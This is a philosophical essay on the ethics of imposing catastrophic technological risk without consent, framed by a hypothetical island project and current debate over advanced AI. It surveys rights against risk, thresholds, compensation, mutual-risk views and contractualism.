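# Imposing technological risk without consent, and using coercion to stop it

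## The question and the terms it uses

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with acts that may or may not harm other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), moral philosophers long left chance to decision theory, the study of rational choice, and considered only situations where the results of an act are settled. That division is hard to defend when one firm, laboratory or state can endanger an entire population, as with nuclear tests, research on dangerous viruses, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and the development of advanced AI. Political philosophy and law are also relevant, since someone must have the right to make such decisions and others may want to use force to prevent them.

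Suppose a company on an island of one million people can run a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone there and a 99% chance of making everyone much better off. The expected number of deaths is 10,000, which is 1% of one million. The company does not want to harm anyone, but it has not asked anyone for consent.

The island is tidier than any real case. The company knows the odds, everyone shares in the gain, nobody overseas is in danger, and no rival is about to start the same project from the next bay. Four questions arise even so:

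1. Does running the project wrong the islanders?
2. Is it aggression, meaning a wrongful first use or threat of force, or a wrongful invasion of rights, that can make a forceful response permissible?
3. Who, if anyone, could have permitted it?
4. Who may stop it, and by what means?

In public argument, people tend to treat these questions as one. When a researcher left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). His complaint falls under the first question and probably the third. Some critics go further and accuse AI developers of aggression. That accusation needs a separate argument, and a case for using force against the developers needs another.

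The questions are relevant now because heads of AI companies describe their own work in terms close to the island's. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the filing that US law requires before a company first sells stock to the public. It warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) if advanced systems lack enough safeguards and oversight (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE 2026). Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November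 that humanity may lose control of self-improving AI, though he also thinks a good outcome is possible (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Amodei has called on the industry to slow down, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI (The National 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*). Anthropic is continuing its work in the meantime, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that it will not slow down alone, for fear of losing to its rivals. Experts disagree about how large the danger is. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the risk of an AI takeover overblown and worries more about centralised control of the technology (TVW 2026, *The AI Regulation Debate*).

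### Risk and uncertainty

"Risk" has at least five technical meanings, three of which matter in the island case. It can mean an unwanted event that may or may not happen (the islanders' deaths), the probability of that event (1%), or the probability multiplied by a measure of the event's severity (10,000 expected deaths). The third meaning became common after a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the standard technical sense in many disciplines today.

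Expected deaths are useful for comparing projects, but the expected toll of 10,000 cannot actually occur, because the company's project will kill either nobody or a million people. Compare a second project that is certain to kill exactly 10,000 islanders, chosen by lottery. It has the same expected deaths, and before the draw each islander faces the same 1% chance of dying. But the second project is certain to kill people, while the company's project will probably kill nobody and might destroy the entire island community. Anyone who thinks these differences matter morally needs more than probability multiplied by severity. For most purposes, the everyday sense of risk, a chance that something bad will happen, is enough, with numbers added where they bear on the argument.

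Decision theorists use "risk" for choices where the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" for choices where they are unknown or only partly known. The economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. Betting on a fair coin is a decision under risk, while installing a newly designed valve is a decision under uncertainty if engineers can only estimate how often it will fail. Strictly speaking, nearly all real decisions are made under uncertainty, and treating one as a decision under risk is a deliberate simplification.

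The meaning of "a 10% chance of human extinction" depends on what a probability is. Placani and Broadhead's *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* sets out two main accounts. On the frequency account, a probability is the share of cases in a large class that have a certain outcome, such as the proportion of men over 60 who have diabetes. An event that happens once, as extinction would, belongs either to no obvious class or to too many, each giving a different probability. On the other account, a probability is a person's degree of belief. Evidence and consistency may constrain that belief, but reasonable people can still differ.

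The estimates for AI are degrees of belief, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) with present methods. He told TVW that the median view in a survey of AI researchers was about a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone if development continues. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has said 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams. Agreement among experts, where it exists, shows only that they hold similar beliefs. A sceptic may fairly distrust the 10%, but a developer who replies that nobody knows the odds has not shown that they are low. The island example sets the figure at 1%, a tenth of the low end of Amodei's range, so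 that the moral questions can be discussed without settling the forecasting dispute.

### Imposing a risk

A *risk imposition* is an act that raises the probability of harm to someone other than the person who acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who throws a brick from a high building without checking whether anyone is below, and contrasts him with a man who throws a brick at somebody. Even if the second man has poor aim, so that both bricks are equally likely to hit a passer-by, the two acts differ because only he is trying to hurt someone. The company on the island, like the first man, is not trying to hurt anyone, but it has checked how many people it is putting at risk. If the risk is unjustified, this knowledge makes the company reckless and not merely careless.

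If the brick lands on empty pavement just after a woman has walked past, and she doesn't notice, she has undergone a *pure risk*, one that never turns into harm and that the person exposed may never learn of. In 99 cases out of 100, the company's project would likewise expose the islanders only to pure risk, and it would also bring them a large benefit. The first of the four questions is therefore mostly about pure risk, and the obvious defence of the company is that it has harmed nobody when all goes well.

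One way to support that defence is to judge acts by their actual results. The encyclopedia gives the example of a bridge that must carry a single, very heavy load. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. The people in charge don't reinforce it, and it holds. Judged by its result, their decision was right, but few people will accept that. The example is good evidence that a decision can be bad whatever its outcome, and so that the company's act on the island can be assessed on the day it throws the switch. It is weaker evidence that anybody was wronged, because one can think that the people in charge acted badly without thinking that the lorry driver who crossed safely has a complaint of his own.

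### Deciding for other people

*Unilateral action* is action by one agent, on its own judgement, that affects others who had no part in the decision. A tenant who calculates that his building will stand without a load-bearing wall, and knocks the wall out, acts unilaterally towards his neighbours even if his calculation is correct. The number of people behind the decision does not matter either. The company could employ thousands and put the project to a vote of its shareholders, and it would still be acting unilaterally towards islanders who had no vote. This includes any islander who would gladly have agreed, because she still had no part in the decision.

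The objection to the tenant is that the choice was not his to make. He lacks what is usually called *legitimacy*, the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. The word also has a second use. The sociologist Max Weber called a system of rule legitimate when the people under it believe in it, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) classes his concept as descriptive, in contrast to normative concepts, which concern whether power or authority is justified. If the islanders adore the company's founder and will go along with anything she decides, she has legitimacy in Weber's sense, but that doesn't settle whether she has any right to risk their lives. An elected island council might be entitled to decide and still be widely distrusted. It is clearer to keep "legitimacy" for the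 right and to call the belief "public acceptance".

Legitimacy also differs from power. The company owns the machine and can switch it on, but that power does not by itself give it the authority to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* draws this distinction between political authority and political power.

Whether a decision is legitimate is a different question from whether it is good, although philosophers disagree about how far the answers can differ. John Rawls held that just institutions are always legitimate, but that unjust ones can be legitimate too. Philip Pettit holds that either quality can exist without the other, since on his view a state might impose a just social order in an improper way. Both were writing about states, so their views apply only loosely to a company. Pettit's view still fits the islanders' grievance better, because they can accept that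 the project was a good bet and still object that the company was not entitled to make it for them.

### Coercion

In *Coercion*, Kiener defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. It may be physical, as when someone pushes or imprisons another person, or work through the victim's own choice, as when a robber says "Your money or your life" and the victim hands over the wallet. Islanders who chain the engineers' doors shut use physical coercion, while a court that threatens the directors with prison uses the second kind. Islanders who persuade the directors by argument do not coerce them.

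Philosophers disagree about whether coercion has to be wrongful. On what Kiener calls moralised views, only illegitimate threats are coercive, so a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is not coercing him. On non-moralised views, the officer coerces the gunman just as a robber coerces a victim, but the officer has a justification. The non-moralised usage is better for the island case. If coercion were wrong by definition, showing that the court may threaten the directors would mean showing that it was not coercing them, and the question of when coercion is permissible would be settled by definition.

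Whether an order counts as a threat can depend on a moral judgment. In an influential 1969 article, Robert Nozick explained a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off than a baseline, and he recognised two baselines: what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. A court might order the directors to shut down the project or lose the plant. If companies on the island normally do as they like, losing the plant would leave the directors worse off than usual, so the order is a threat by the first baseline. But if they had no right to run the project and the court has every right to seize the plant, seizure leaves them no worse off than morality allows, so the order is not a threat by the second. The fourth question would then rely on a definition of "threat" that already depends on answers to the first and third.

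*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) offers an alternative to Nozick's focus on threats and the pressure they put on the will. As Kiener summarises Anderson's view, one party coerces another by using a significant difference in power to constrain or alter what the other can do. This definition suits the island case well because it covers both the court's order and the chained doors without prejudging whether either is justified. However, Kiener reports that defenders of non-moralised views, which leave morality out of the definition, often admit that they cannot directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid. This would matter if the company obtained the islanders' agreement under pressure.

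### Where the answers come apart

Some wrongs are not aggression. If the company promises the island council a hearing, breaks the promise, and runs a perfectly safe project, it wrongs the council, which may demand an apology or perhaps compensation. But nobody would say that the company had attacked the council or that the council could respond with force. So showing that the dangerous project wrongs the islanders is not enough to show that it is aggression. That further claim has to rest on something about risk itself, such as the gravity of the threatened harm or the kind of right at stake.

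It may also be permissible to stop people who have done nothing blameworthy. A technician might start the machine with no way of knowing that it is dangerous. Placani and Broadhead distinguish causing a result from being morally responsible for it. On most accounts, moral responsibility also requires knowledge and control. The technician lacks the knowledge, but most people would still let the islanders cut the power. It is harder to say how much they may do to the technician himself, and his innocence plausibly matters to that question.

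The third question is similarly independent. If the project is wrong only because the company had no authority to choose it, permission from the right body would make it acceptable. But if the danger is too great for anyone to impose, a council vote would not make the project acceptable, and a council that approved it would also be acting wrongly. Two islanders can therefore agree that the company is acting wrongly today but disagree about whether to hold a referendum.

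Finally, even when a wrong may be stopped, not everyone may be entitled to stop it. A creditor with a just claim to her money still may not break into the debtor's house to collect it, because enforcing the claim is a court's job. John Locke's political theory offers one explanation. Without a government, each person holds political authority under natural law, which is too general to rule a society and cannot enforce itself. Through a social contract, people transfer that authority to a state. If the islanders have made such a transfer, the council may be entitled to close the plant, while a neighbour who blows it up on the same evidence and for the same reason exercises authority he has given away. But Locke made the transfer conditional. A government that fails to secure consent or oversteps natural law loses its claim to obedience, so the neighbour's case would look stronger if the company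 had bribed the council to ignore the risk.

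## Whether people have a right not to be put at risk

A neighbour who appeals to natural law against the company has to show that the project violates somebody's rights. That would be easy if the machine were certain to kill someone. When it will probably kill nobody, the natural-rights tradition going back to Locke offers surprisingly little help. Robert Nozick admitted this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which mostly argues from within that tradition. In chapter 4 he asked how small a chance of a rights-violating harm still violates the rights of the person exposed to it, but he did not find an answer.

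Robert Nozick considered a rule under which an act violates a person's rights if the expected harm to her, its probability times its severity, reaches a fixed value. The rule sensibly allows people to impose only a smaller chance of a more serious harm. But nobody has a principled way to choose the value. The natural-rights tradition sets no minimum for harms that are certain to happen, since it holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Suppose, for illustration, that a death counts as a loss of $10 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone then has an expected cost of one cent, the same as the theft of a penny. If that theft violates rights, then under this rule so does almost anything that slightly endangers a stranger.

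### The problem of paralysis

Philosophers call this the *problem of paralysis*. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Each person has a right that others not kill or injure her.
2. If a person has a right that others not bring about some outcome, she also has a right that they do nothing to raise its probability.
3. Nearly every ordinary activity raises, at least slightly, the probability that someone else will die or get hurt.
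4. It is wrong to do what another person has a right that one not do.
5. So nearly every ordinary activity is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses driving through a town as an example of imposing risk on the people who live there. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, uses making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills the neighbour. Asking permission does not help much, because if every resident had to agree before anyone could drive, any resident could veto it and nobody would be able to drive.

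Step 3 is hard to deny and few people want to give up step 1, so most replies weaken step 2 (often called the Risk Thesis) or step 4. Dropping the right against risk may not solve the problem. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) combine the ordinary moral constraint on doing harm with the claim that everyday actions have large, unforeseeable long-run effects. They derive the similarly absurd conclusion that people should try to do as little as possible.

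### What a pure risk does to a sleeper

Without step 2, if people had no right against mere chances of harm, the company's defence that it harms nobody when all goes well would succeed.

Smith's opening case makes this hard to accept. A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeper's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out. Smith thinks the case has the usual marks of an infringed right, since no amount of pleasure could justify the act, a bystander could have used force to prevent it, and a court could fairly punish it. He treats these marks as evidence that further argument could overturn. A sceptic can question them, because a bystander who grabs the gun doesn't know where the bullet is, so perhaps she is only protecting the sleeper's right not to be killed. But if the sleeper heard the story ten years later, he would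 surely feel that the man had done something to *him*.

Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a man who feels no fear, and the gun doesn't fire. Fear can't explain why this was wrong, and the legal philosopher Stephen Perry has argued that harm can't either, because being put at risk isn't itself a harm. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) explains his argument with a toxin that makes 25% of exposed adults seriously ill. If the illness depends on a hidden trait, each person either has the trait or lacks it. The 25% describes the group and our ignorance about its members, and doesn't change any individual's condition. Similarly, once the cylinder stops, the bullet is either under the hammer or somewhere else, and the one-in-six chance (assuming six chambers) describes only what an observer could know.

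Perry thinks the shooter may still have wronged the sleeper, because rights protect people's secondary interest in not facing danger as well as their primary interest in not suffering harm. He later conceded that his analysis fits only some risks. A toxin may leave changes in the body that make disease more likely, and Steigleder is willing to call that increased danger a harm.

Heidi Hurd, another legal philosopher, doubts that imposing a risk is a wrong at all. In a 2018 book review for Jotwell, Kenneth Simons cites her among scholars who separate permissible from impermissible risks by weighing costs against benefits. On that approach, a careless driver may have taken a risk that its benefits to society didn't justify, without wronging the pedestrian she missed.

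In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that a driver who endangers a pedestrian wrongs them, because risk limits autonomy. He compares imposing risk to laying a trap. If someone hides a trap two metres to your left, you can no longer safely go that way, even if you never learn of the trap and never wanted to go there. A dangerous driver likewise removes safe options from everyone nearby.

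The trap analogy works well for traps and fairly well for roads, but badly for the sleeper, who wasn't choosing among options. Simons illustrates the problem with the example of a man sitting in a chair. If you fire a gun that will kill him only if he stays perfectly still, you have closed off one option. If you rig a device that will kill him if he moves, you have closed off every option except that one. The device is far worse if we count options, but if he plans to stay in the chair, the gun is the greater threat to him, because what he minds is the danger of dying. Steigleder makes a similar point about roadworks. Holes in the pavement restrict movement by forcing people to walk around them, but nobody has a complaint if the holes are visible and fenced off.

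Another objection is Perry's worry about determinism. If the chamber was always going to be empty, lying there was always safe, and the shooter closed off no options. *What's Wrong with Risk* (2019) raises a general form of this objection against existing accounts of why pure risks are wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether Oberdiek's view treats risk itself as a harm. In *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, Rowe groups him with Claire Finkelstein, who holds that a raised chance of harm is itself a harm, while Steigleder reads him as agreeing with Perry that it isn't. A right could protect someone's options whether or not losing them counts as harm, so the disagreement matters little.

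Placani argues more narrowly that a risk can be both a wrong and a harm when someone intentionally imposes it on a person who hasn't consented. This covers the revolver, but it doesn't clearly cover the company, which foresees the danger without wanting it. Smith doubts that intention matters so much. Suppose a man's toaster is broken, and a third party offers him toast if he will play roulette on the sleeper. He has no wish to endanger anyone, yet his act is hardly better than in the original case, because being willing to impose a grave risk for a trivial reward is about as bad as wanting to impose it. The company can fairly reply that its reward is not trivial, but its lack of intent to harm is a weak defence.

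Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the wrong is *domination*, which means being subject to another's power to interfere with you when you have no control over how it is used. The shooter has the sleeper's life in his power and answers to nobody. This account withstands the worry about determinism better than the trap does, because the unequal relationship is real wherever the bullet lies. It also explains why the islanders have a complaint even if nobody is harmed, since their survival was at the company's discretion. But the company has that power as soon as it owns the machine, even if it never runs any risk. Domination therefore explains what is wrong with the company having this power better than it explains what changes when the company uses it.

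Steigleder's own answer accepts Perry's starting point. In one example, two people enter a room and find a pistol on a table. One picks it up and, without checking whether it is loaded, points it at the other and pulls the trigger. The magazine is empty, so there was never any danger, but he still shouldn't have done it. People can only act on what they have reason to believe, and he had reason to believe that the pistol might be loaded. Anyone with a duty not to kill must therefore have some duty concerning acts that, on the evidence, might kill. Judith Jarvis Thomson held instead that what a person ought to do depends only on the actual facts, which makes it difficult to say what duty he broke.

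Steigleder's argument seems the most promising of these. It doesn't rely on a special kind of harm or a hidden loss of options, and it applies to the company as directly as to the man with the pistol. However, it supports only a right against risks imposed *without sufficient reason*. Unless somebody explains what counts as sufficient, imposing the toaster's risk might still violate that right.

### A threshold

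One obvious repair is to give people a right only against being exposed to a chance of harm above some threshold, which roulette exceeds and toast does not. This again raises Nozick's difficulty about where to set the threshold, and Smith describes two cases that cause trouble wherever it is set.

Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. The man with the revolver now picks it at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. The sleeper's chance of dying is one in 600,000, so the man has not violated the right. Yet it still seems that a bystander could rightly stop him and a court could rightly punish him. With enough revolvers, the risk would fall below any threshold above zero.

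In the other case, from David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would face a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. Or he can dump it in a river with a million people downstream, each of whom would face a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those figures, only dumping in the pond violates anybody's rights. But if the million risks are independent, the chance that dumping in the river harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%, so a threshold applied to each person's risk would favour the more dangerous choice.

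The company's project carries a 1% risk of death, which exceeds any threshold that people would be likely to accept. A higher threshold would allow a stranger to aim a hundred-chamber revolver with one bullet in it at a sleeping person and pull the trigger. But suppose the engineers cut the risk to one in a million. If the threshold is one in 500,000, no islander has a complaint any more. The improved project poses the same risk to each person as the river does. As with the lottery that kills 10,000 islanders, a threshold for each person cannot distinguish scattered deaths from the loss of the whole community, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases.

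A threshold also deals badly with many small risks that add up. Suppose each of the million islanders runs a project with a one-in-100-million chance of destroying the island. No project comes near the threshold, but together they have about a 1% chance of killing everyone, which is as bad as the company's original plan. Nozick saw this problem. Banning all the projects would be needlessly strict, because some of them could go ahead safely, but then someone has to decide which ones. He noted that without a government, nobody has the capacity or the right to decide.

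Smith's own proposal keeps the threshold but changes what it measures. It would measure how much special explanation a bad outcome would need, rather than how probable the outcome is. If the sleeper dies, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If toast kills the neighbour, something else must explain the death, such as faulty wiring, a gas leak or a cook who fell asleep. On this measure roulette is always high-risk, however many revolvers are on the table, and toast is low-risk. Smith gives only a tentative reason for basing a right on this measure, that a person is less fully responsible for a death that required outside interference.

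Under the proposal, whether the company acts wrongly depends on where the 1% risk comes from. If one run in a hundred would destroy the island even when the machine works normally, the project is like roulette. If disaster would take a chain of unlikely failures, it is more like a toaster. A developer of a new technology may not know which of these it is building. Ignoring probability altogether would be alarming when an entire island is at stake, so it is reassuring that Smith allows both kinds of threshold to apply together.

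### Risks to freedom and risks to well-being

Steigleder prefers to sort risks by how a general rule about them would affect people. To the right not to be put at risk without sufficient reason, he adds a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. A total ban on such activities would certainly reduce people's freedom, while the harms it prevented would be only possible. When a ban would be disproportionate for this reason, he calls the risk a *risk to freedom*, and the activity is generally permitted. When a general permission would leave others badly exposed, he calls it a *risk to well-being*, and the activity is forbidden unless something special justifies it.

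Minor risks are usually permitted. You may drink coffee over a borrowed book if you are careful and can replace it, but not if it is a signed first edition. Some potentially lethal risks are also permitted, if they threaten single individuals and the agent can control them. Driving, for example, is permitted only while the driver is careful and paying attention.

Steigleder's forbidden class includes every risk that would harm a great many people if things went wrong, even one that appears controllable, so the island project falls into it however good its engineers are. The company therefore needs a special justification. Steigleder accepts the consent of those affected, which the company doesn't have. He also accepts emergencies in which the action protects more important rights, and practices that society needs in order to avoid greater risks. The company would have a serious case if a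 volcano had a 5% chance of killing everyone and the project were the only way to prevent it.

Making everyone much better off is a weaker reason for imposing a risk. Steigleder counts prosperity in a project's favor where it helps secure people's rights, as he thinks it may in a market economy, so a project that paid for hospitals would have some justification. But he also requires the community to act as insurer for those on whom the risk falls, and it can't do that if everyone on the island dies.

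When every islander runs a small project, each only contributes to a danger that none could remove by stopping alone. Steigleder treats car exhaust the same way and concludes that the state has to regulate the total amount.

This approach improves on a bare threshold because it considers the agent's position as well as the victim's, but its key terms are imprecise. A driver has to be "sufficiently certain" of not killing anyone, and it is hard to say how certain that is without naming a probability. The catastrophe rule might seem to forbid even cooking, since a kitchen fire could conceivably burn down a town. Steigleder counts only realistic possibilities as risks, which presumably permits cooking, but "realistic" then serves to some extent as a threshold. He acknowledges that his criteria are partly vague and says that nobody should expect a risk ethics to answer every case exactly.

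### Infringing the right and paying for it

McCarthy keeps step 2 and rejects step 4. If you fall suddenly ill and the only drug that can save you belongs to someone you have no time to ask, taking it infringes the owner's right but is permissible. In the same way, McCarthy thinks, making toast infringes the neighbours' rights but is permissible because the reasons for doing it outweigh the burden on them. His view gives the right answer about the river, since dumping the chemical there infringes a million people's rights, while dumping it in the pond infringes one person's.

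The drawback is that rights become too easy to override. Saving a life is a good reason to override someone's right, but wanting toast instead of bread is a weak reason for doing anything. If so small a pleasure can outweigh a right, then the objection that the company infringes a million rights is weaker than it seems. Whether the company may impose the risk would depend entirely on how its benefits compare with the danger.

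A right not to be put at risk might be worth more if people who impose risks had a duty to pay compensation. Nozick set out three policies for a risky act. Society could forbid it, permit it if the agent pays those who are harmed, or permit it if the agent pays everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not harm results.

Compensating only the people who are harmed is the cheapest option to run, and it works for damage such as dented cars. On the island, though, allowing the project on condition that the company compensates victims would be the same as allowing it for free. If the project succeeds, the company owes nothing because nobody has been harmed, and if it fails, nobody is alive to collect.

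For risks of death, Nozick suggested that the law could award compensation to the victim's estate and let each person sell the claim while still alive. If the award were $1 million and the chance of death 1%, an islander could sell her claim for at most $10,000. Nozick accepted that this wouldn't fully compensate anyone who died. The buyers would also have to live overseas, out of danger, and somebody would have to be able to pay them. A million deaths at $1 million each comes to $1 trillion, and if the company cannot cover that, the claims are nearly worthless. If the danger were to all of humanity, no buyer would be out of danger, and the claims would be worth nothing.

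Paying everyone in advance avoids the problem that the dead cannot be compensated, since each islander has a 99% chance of living to spend the money. The objection to this scheme concerns its terms. Nozick distinguished full compensation, which leaves a person no worse off in her own eyes, from the usually higher price she could have bargained for. An agent who acts first and pays only full compensation afterwards keeps all the gains from a deal the other person never got to negotiate.

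Fear matters too. A man might envy a neighbour who broke his arm and received $2,000 in compensation. But if someone told him that they might break his arm next month and would pay him $2,000 if they did, he would spend the month afraid. Nozick would allow intrusions with compensation only where people don't fear them and where getting agreement beforehand is impossible or very costly. A one-in-a-hundred chance of dying along with everyone they know would probably frighten the islanders, and the company knows where they live, so it could ask for their agreement.

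Compensating everyone exposed to everyday risks would be impractical because it would take too many payments. Someone who makes toast would owe each neighbour a tiny fraction of a cent every morning. If each of the million islanders ran a similar project, each would owe something to the 999,999 others, for a total of almost a trillion payments. But because the projects are alike, the payments would cancel out, so the islanders might as well agree to let each other carry on.

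### Mutual risk

Charles Fried thought people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, because each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends in return for giving others the same freedom. Sven Ove Hansson's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts with a defeasible right against risk, one that holds unless something overrides it. Overriding it can be acceptable when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, you may endanger me by driving because I may do the same to you. The exchange can cover different kinds of risk, so someone without a car may benefit from being allowed to impose other risks.

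This is the most natural explanation of why driving is acceptable. A ban would also deprive most people of something important, and Nozick thought this mattered in itself. He thought that if society stops a person with epilepsy from driving, it owes him compensation for the disadvantage, because nearly everyone drives and life without it is hard. But it owes nothing to someone it stops from playing Russian roulette on others. Nor do people living near a factory owe anything to its owner if they stop him from using an efficient but very risky process, even one that does no harm when things go well. The company on the island closely resembles that owner, though it might describe its project as "earning a living", which everybody does, and Nozick conceded that nearly any act looks ordinary under some description.

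Smith doubts that it matters much whether a risky activity is ordinary. Making toast would be acceptable even if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and playing Russian roulette on sleeping people would still be wrong if it were an old and cherished custom.

On the original island, the company gets to risk the islanders' lives, and they get no comparable permission in return. Hansson's exchanges can include benefits as well as risks, so the company could count the islanders' 99% chance of being much better off as their side of the bargain. That still wouldn't make it a fair system of exchange, because people take part in such a system over time, on terms that apply to everyone, while the company offers a single transaction on terms it wrote alone.

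If every islander had an identical project with its own 1% chance of killing everyone, the exchange of risks would be perfectly mutual and also disastrous. If the failures are independent, the chance that the island survives *n* projects is 0.99^*n*, which falls below one half at the 69th project. With a million projects, survival is practically impossible. Reciprocity doesn't justify a risk when the system as a whole is ruinous, and Hansson's condition that the system must work to each person's advantage rules this one out.

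If the risk is one in 100 million per project, the total danger is back to about 1% and everyone has the same permission, which makes the arrangement more like traffic. But a car crash kills only a few people. The rest of the town can look after the families, punish the driver and lower the speed limit, and those who keep driving still get their side of the exchange. One failed project would kill everyone on the island, leaving nobody to benefit from the exchange or change the rules.

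Even in ordinary traffic, the risks are less mutual than they look. Steigleder points out that some pedestrians and cyclists never drive, and he doubts that anyone can check whether the different risks people impose on each other balance. Oberdiek replies that people who avoid one risky practice still benefit from being allowed to impose risks in general. An Amish farmer who rejects cars presumably does other things that endanger his neighbours. That reply works better for adults than for children. Nozick observed that a child who dies from a risk others imposed has received no benefit comparable to theirs, and that saying every adult once faced the same risk as a child hardly helps. On the island, the children would die with everyone else, whether one company had a project or every adult did.

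## How much risk the benefits can justify

The company can't justify the risk by reciprocity, but it might be able to justify it by the project's benefits. The usual way to weigh benefits against risks is to calculate the *expected value*, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose success would be worth five extra good years to each islander, and failure would take an average of 40 years from each of them. The expected gain is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 40, or 4.55 years per person. On these figures the project is a very good bet, and anyone who wants to forbid it has to explain why the islanders should go without those years.

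But expected value ignores who gains and who loses. Suppose the benefits go to a billion customers overseas while the islanders still bear all the risk. At $10 million a death, the 10,000 expected deaths cost $100 billion, so the project passes if each customer can expect to gain $101. Even certain death for everyone on the island would cost only $10 trillion, and a gain of $1,251 for each of the world's eight billion people would outweigh it. Enough small gains will exceed any finite price, even if a defender of the method puts a higher price on a life or gives extra weight to the worst losses.

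### Contractualism before and after the fact

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism rules out that sum. On his view, an act is wrong if it is disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, each based on what it would do to someone in their position, and nobody may add other people's objections to their own. An objection is unreasonable if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him is wrong however many people it would spare, because Bob would lose his life and the strongest objection on the other side is one person's slight discomfort.

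Bob's death is certain, while most objections to technology concern a chance of harm. Contractualists disagree about how to weigh such a chance. *Ex ante* contractualism, which Johann Frick defended in a 2015 article on social risk, judges a principle by each person's prospects beforehand, so a small chance of injury is a small burden. *Ex post* contractualism judges it by how people will fare in the expected outcome, so if somebody is almost sure to get hurt, that person's objection counts in full, even though nobody can yet say who it will be.

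Endörfer's main example is air travel, where pieces of aircraft occasionally fall off in flight. Ten million people who never fly live under the flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury over a lifetime. On the *ex ante* view, each can complain only of that chance, which is a lighter burden than giving up flying, so air travel is permissible. But the expected number of injuries is ten, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. On the *ex post* view, air travel is wrong, at least if the victims receive no compensation, because someone will almost certainly suffer an injury such as losing an arm, which is worse than anything a passenger loses by staying on the ground.

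Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* that no version of contractualism can handle ordinary risk. Almost everything people do might hurt someone, so a theory that lets each possible victim object would rule out all action. She argues that the only way to regulate such conduct is to let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one, a trade that contractualists reject. Korbinian Rüger makes a related objection to Frick, that the *ex ante* view hides trade-offs between different people, and he would rather amend the *ex post* view.

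Fried's criticism is right about air travel, where the *ex post* view could rule out flying altogether and the *ex ante* view avoids this by treating a nearly certain injury as ten million negligible risks. But that doesn't mean contractualism reduces to expected value. In the overseas version of the island project, each islander's 1% chance of death is valued at $100,000 at the same price per life, far more than any single customer's $101. So even the lenient *ex ante* view forbids the project, however many customers there are.

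The original project, where the islanders themselves gain, is harder for the theory. The *ex ante* view permits it if the expected gain of 4.55 years is real. The *ex post* view may discount the danger, because Endörfer restricts full-strength objections to cases where someone is almost certain to suffer the harm. The lottery that kills exactly 10,000 islanders meets this condition, but the company's project does not, since there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. It is odd for a theory to be stricter about 10,000 scattered deaths than about the possible death of everyone.

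A contractualist could reply that Scanlon's test applies to general principles, not to single acts. If a principle permits anyone to run a project with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and enough people do so, a catastrophe is almost certain, as in the case where every islander had a project. This seems to be the best reply available, but it means that whether the company's project is wrong depends on what other companies might do under the same permission.

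### What the losers are owed

Compensation makes the *ex post* view less restrictive. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses his left arm when a piece of an aircraft falls on him. If $500,000 would fully make up for the injury and Jeb is sure to receive it, he no longer has a decisive objection to air travel, even *ex post*.

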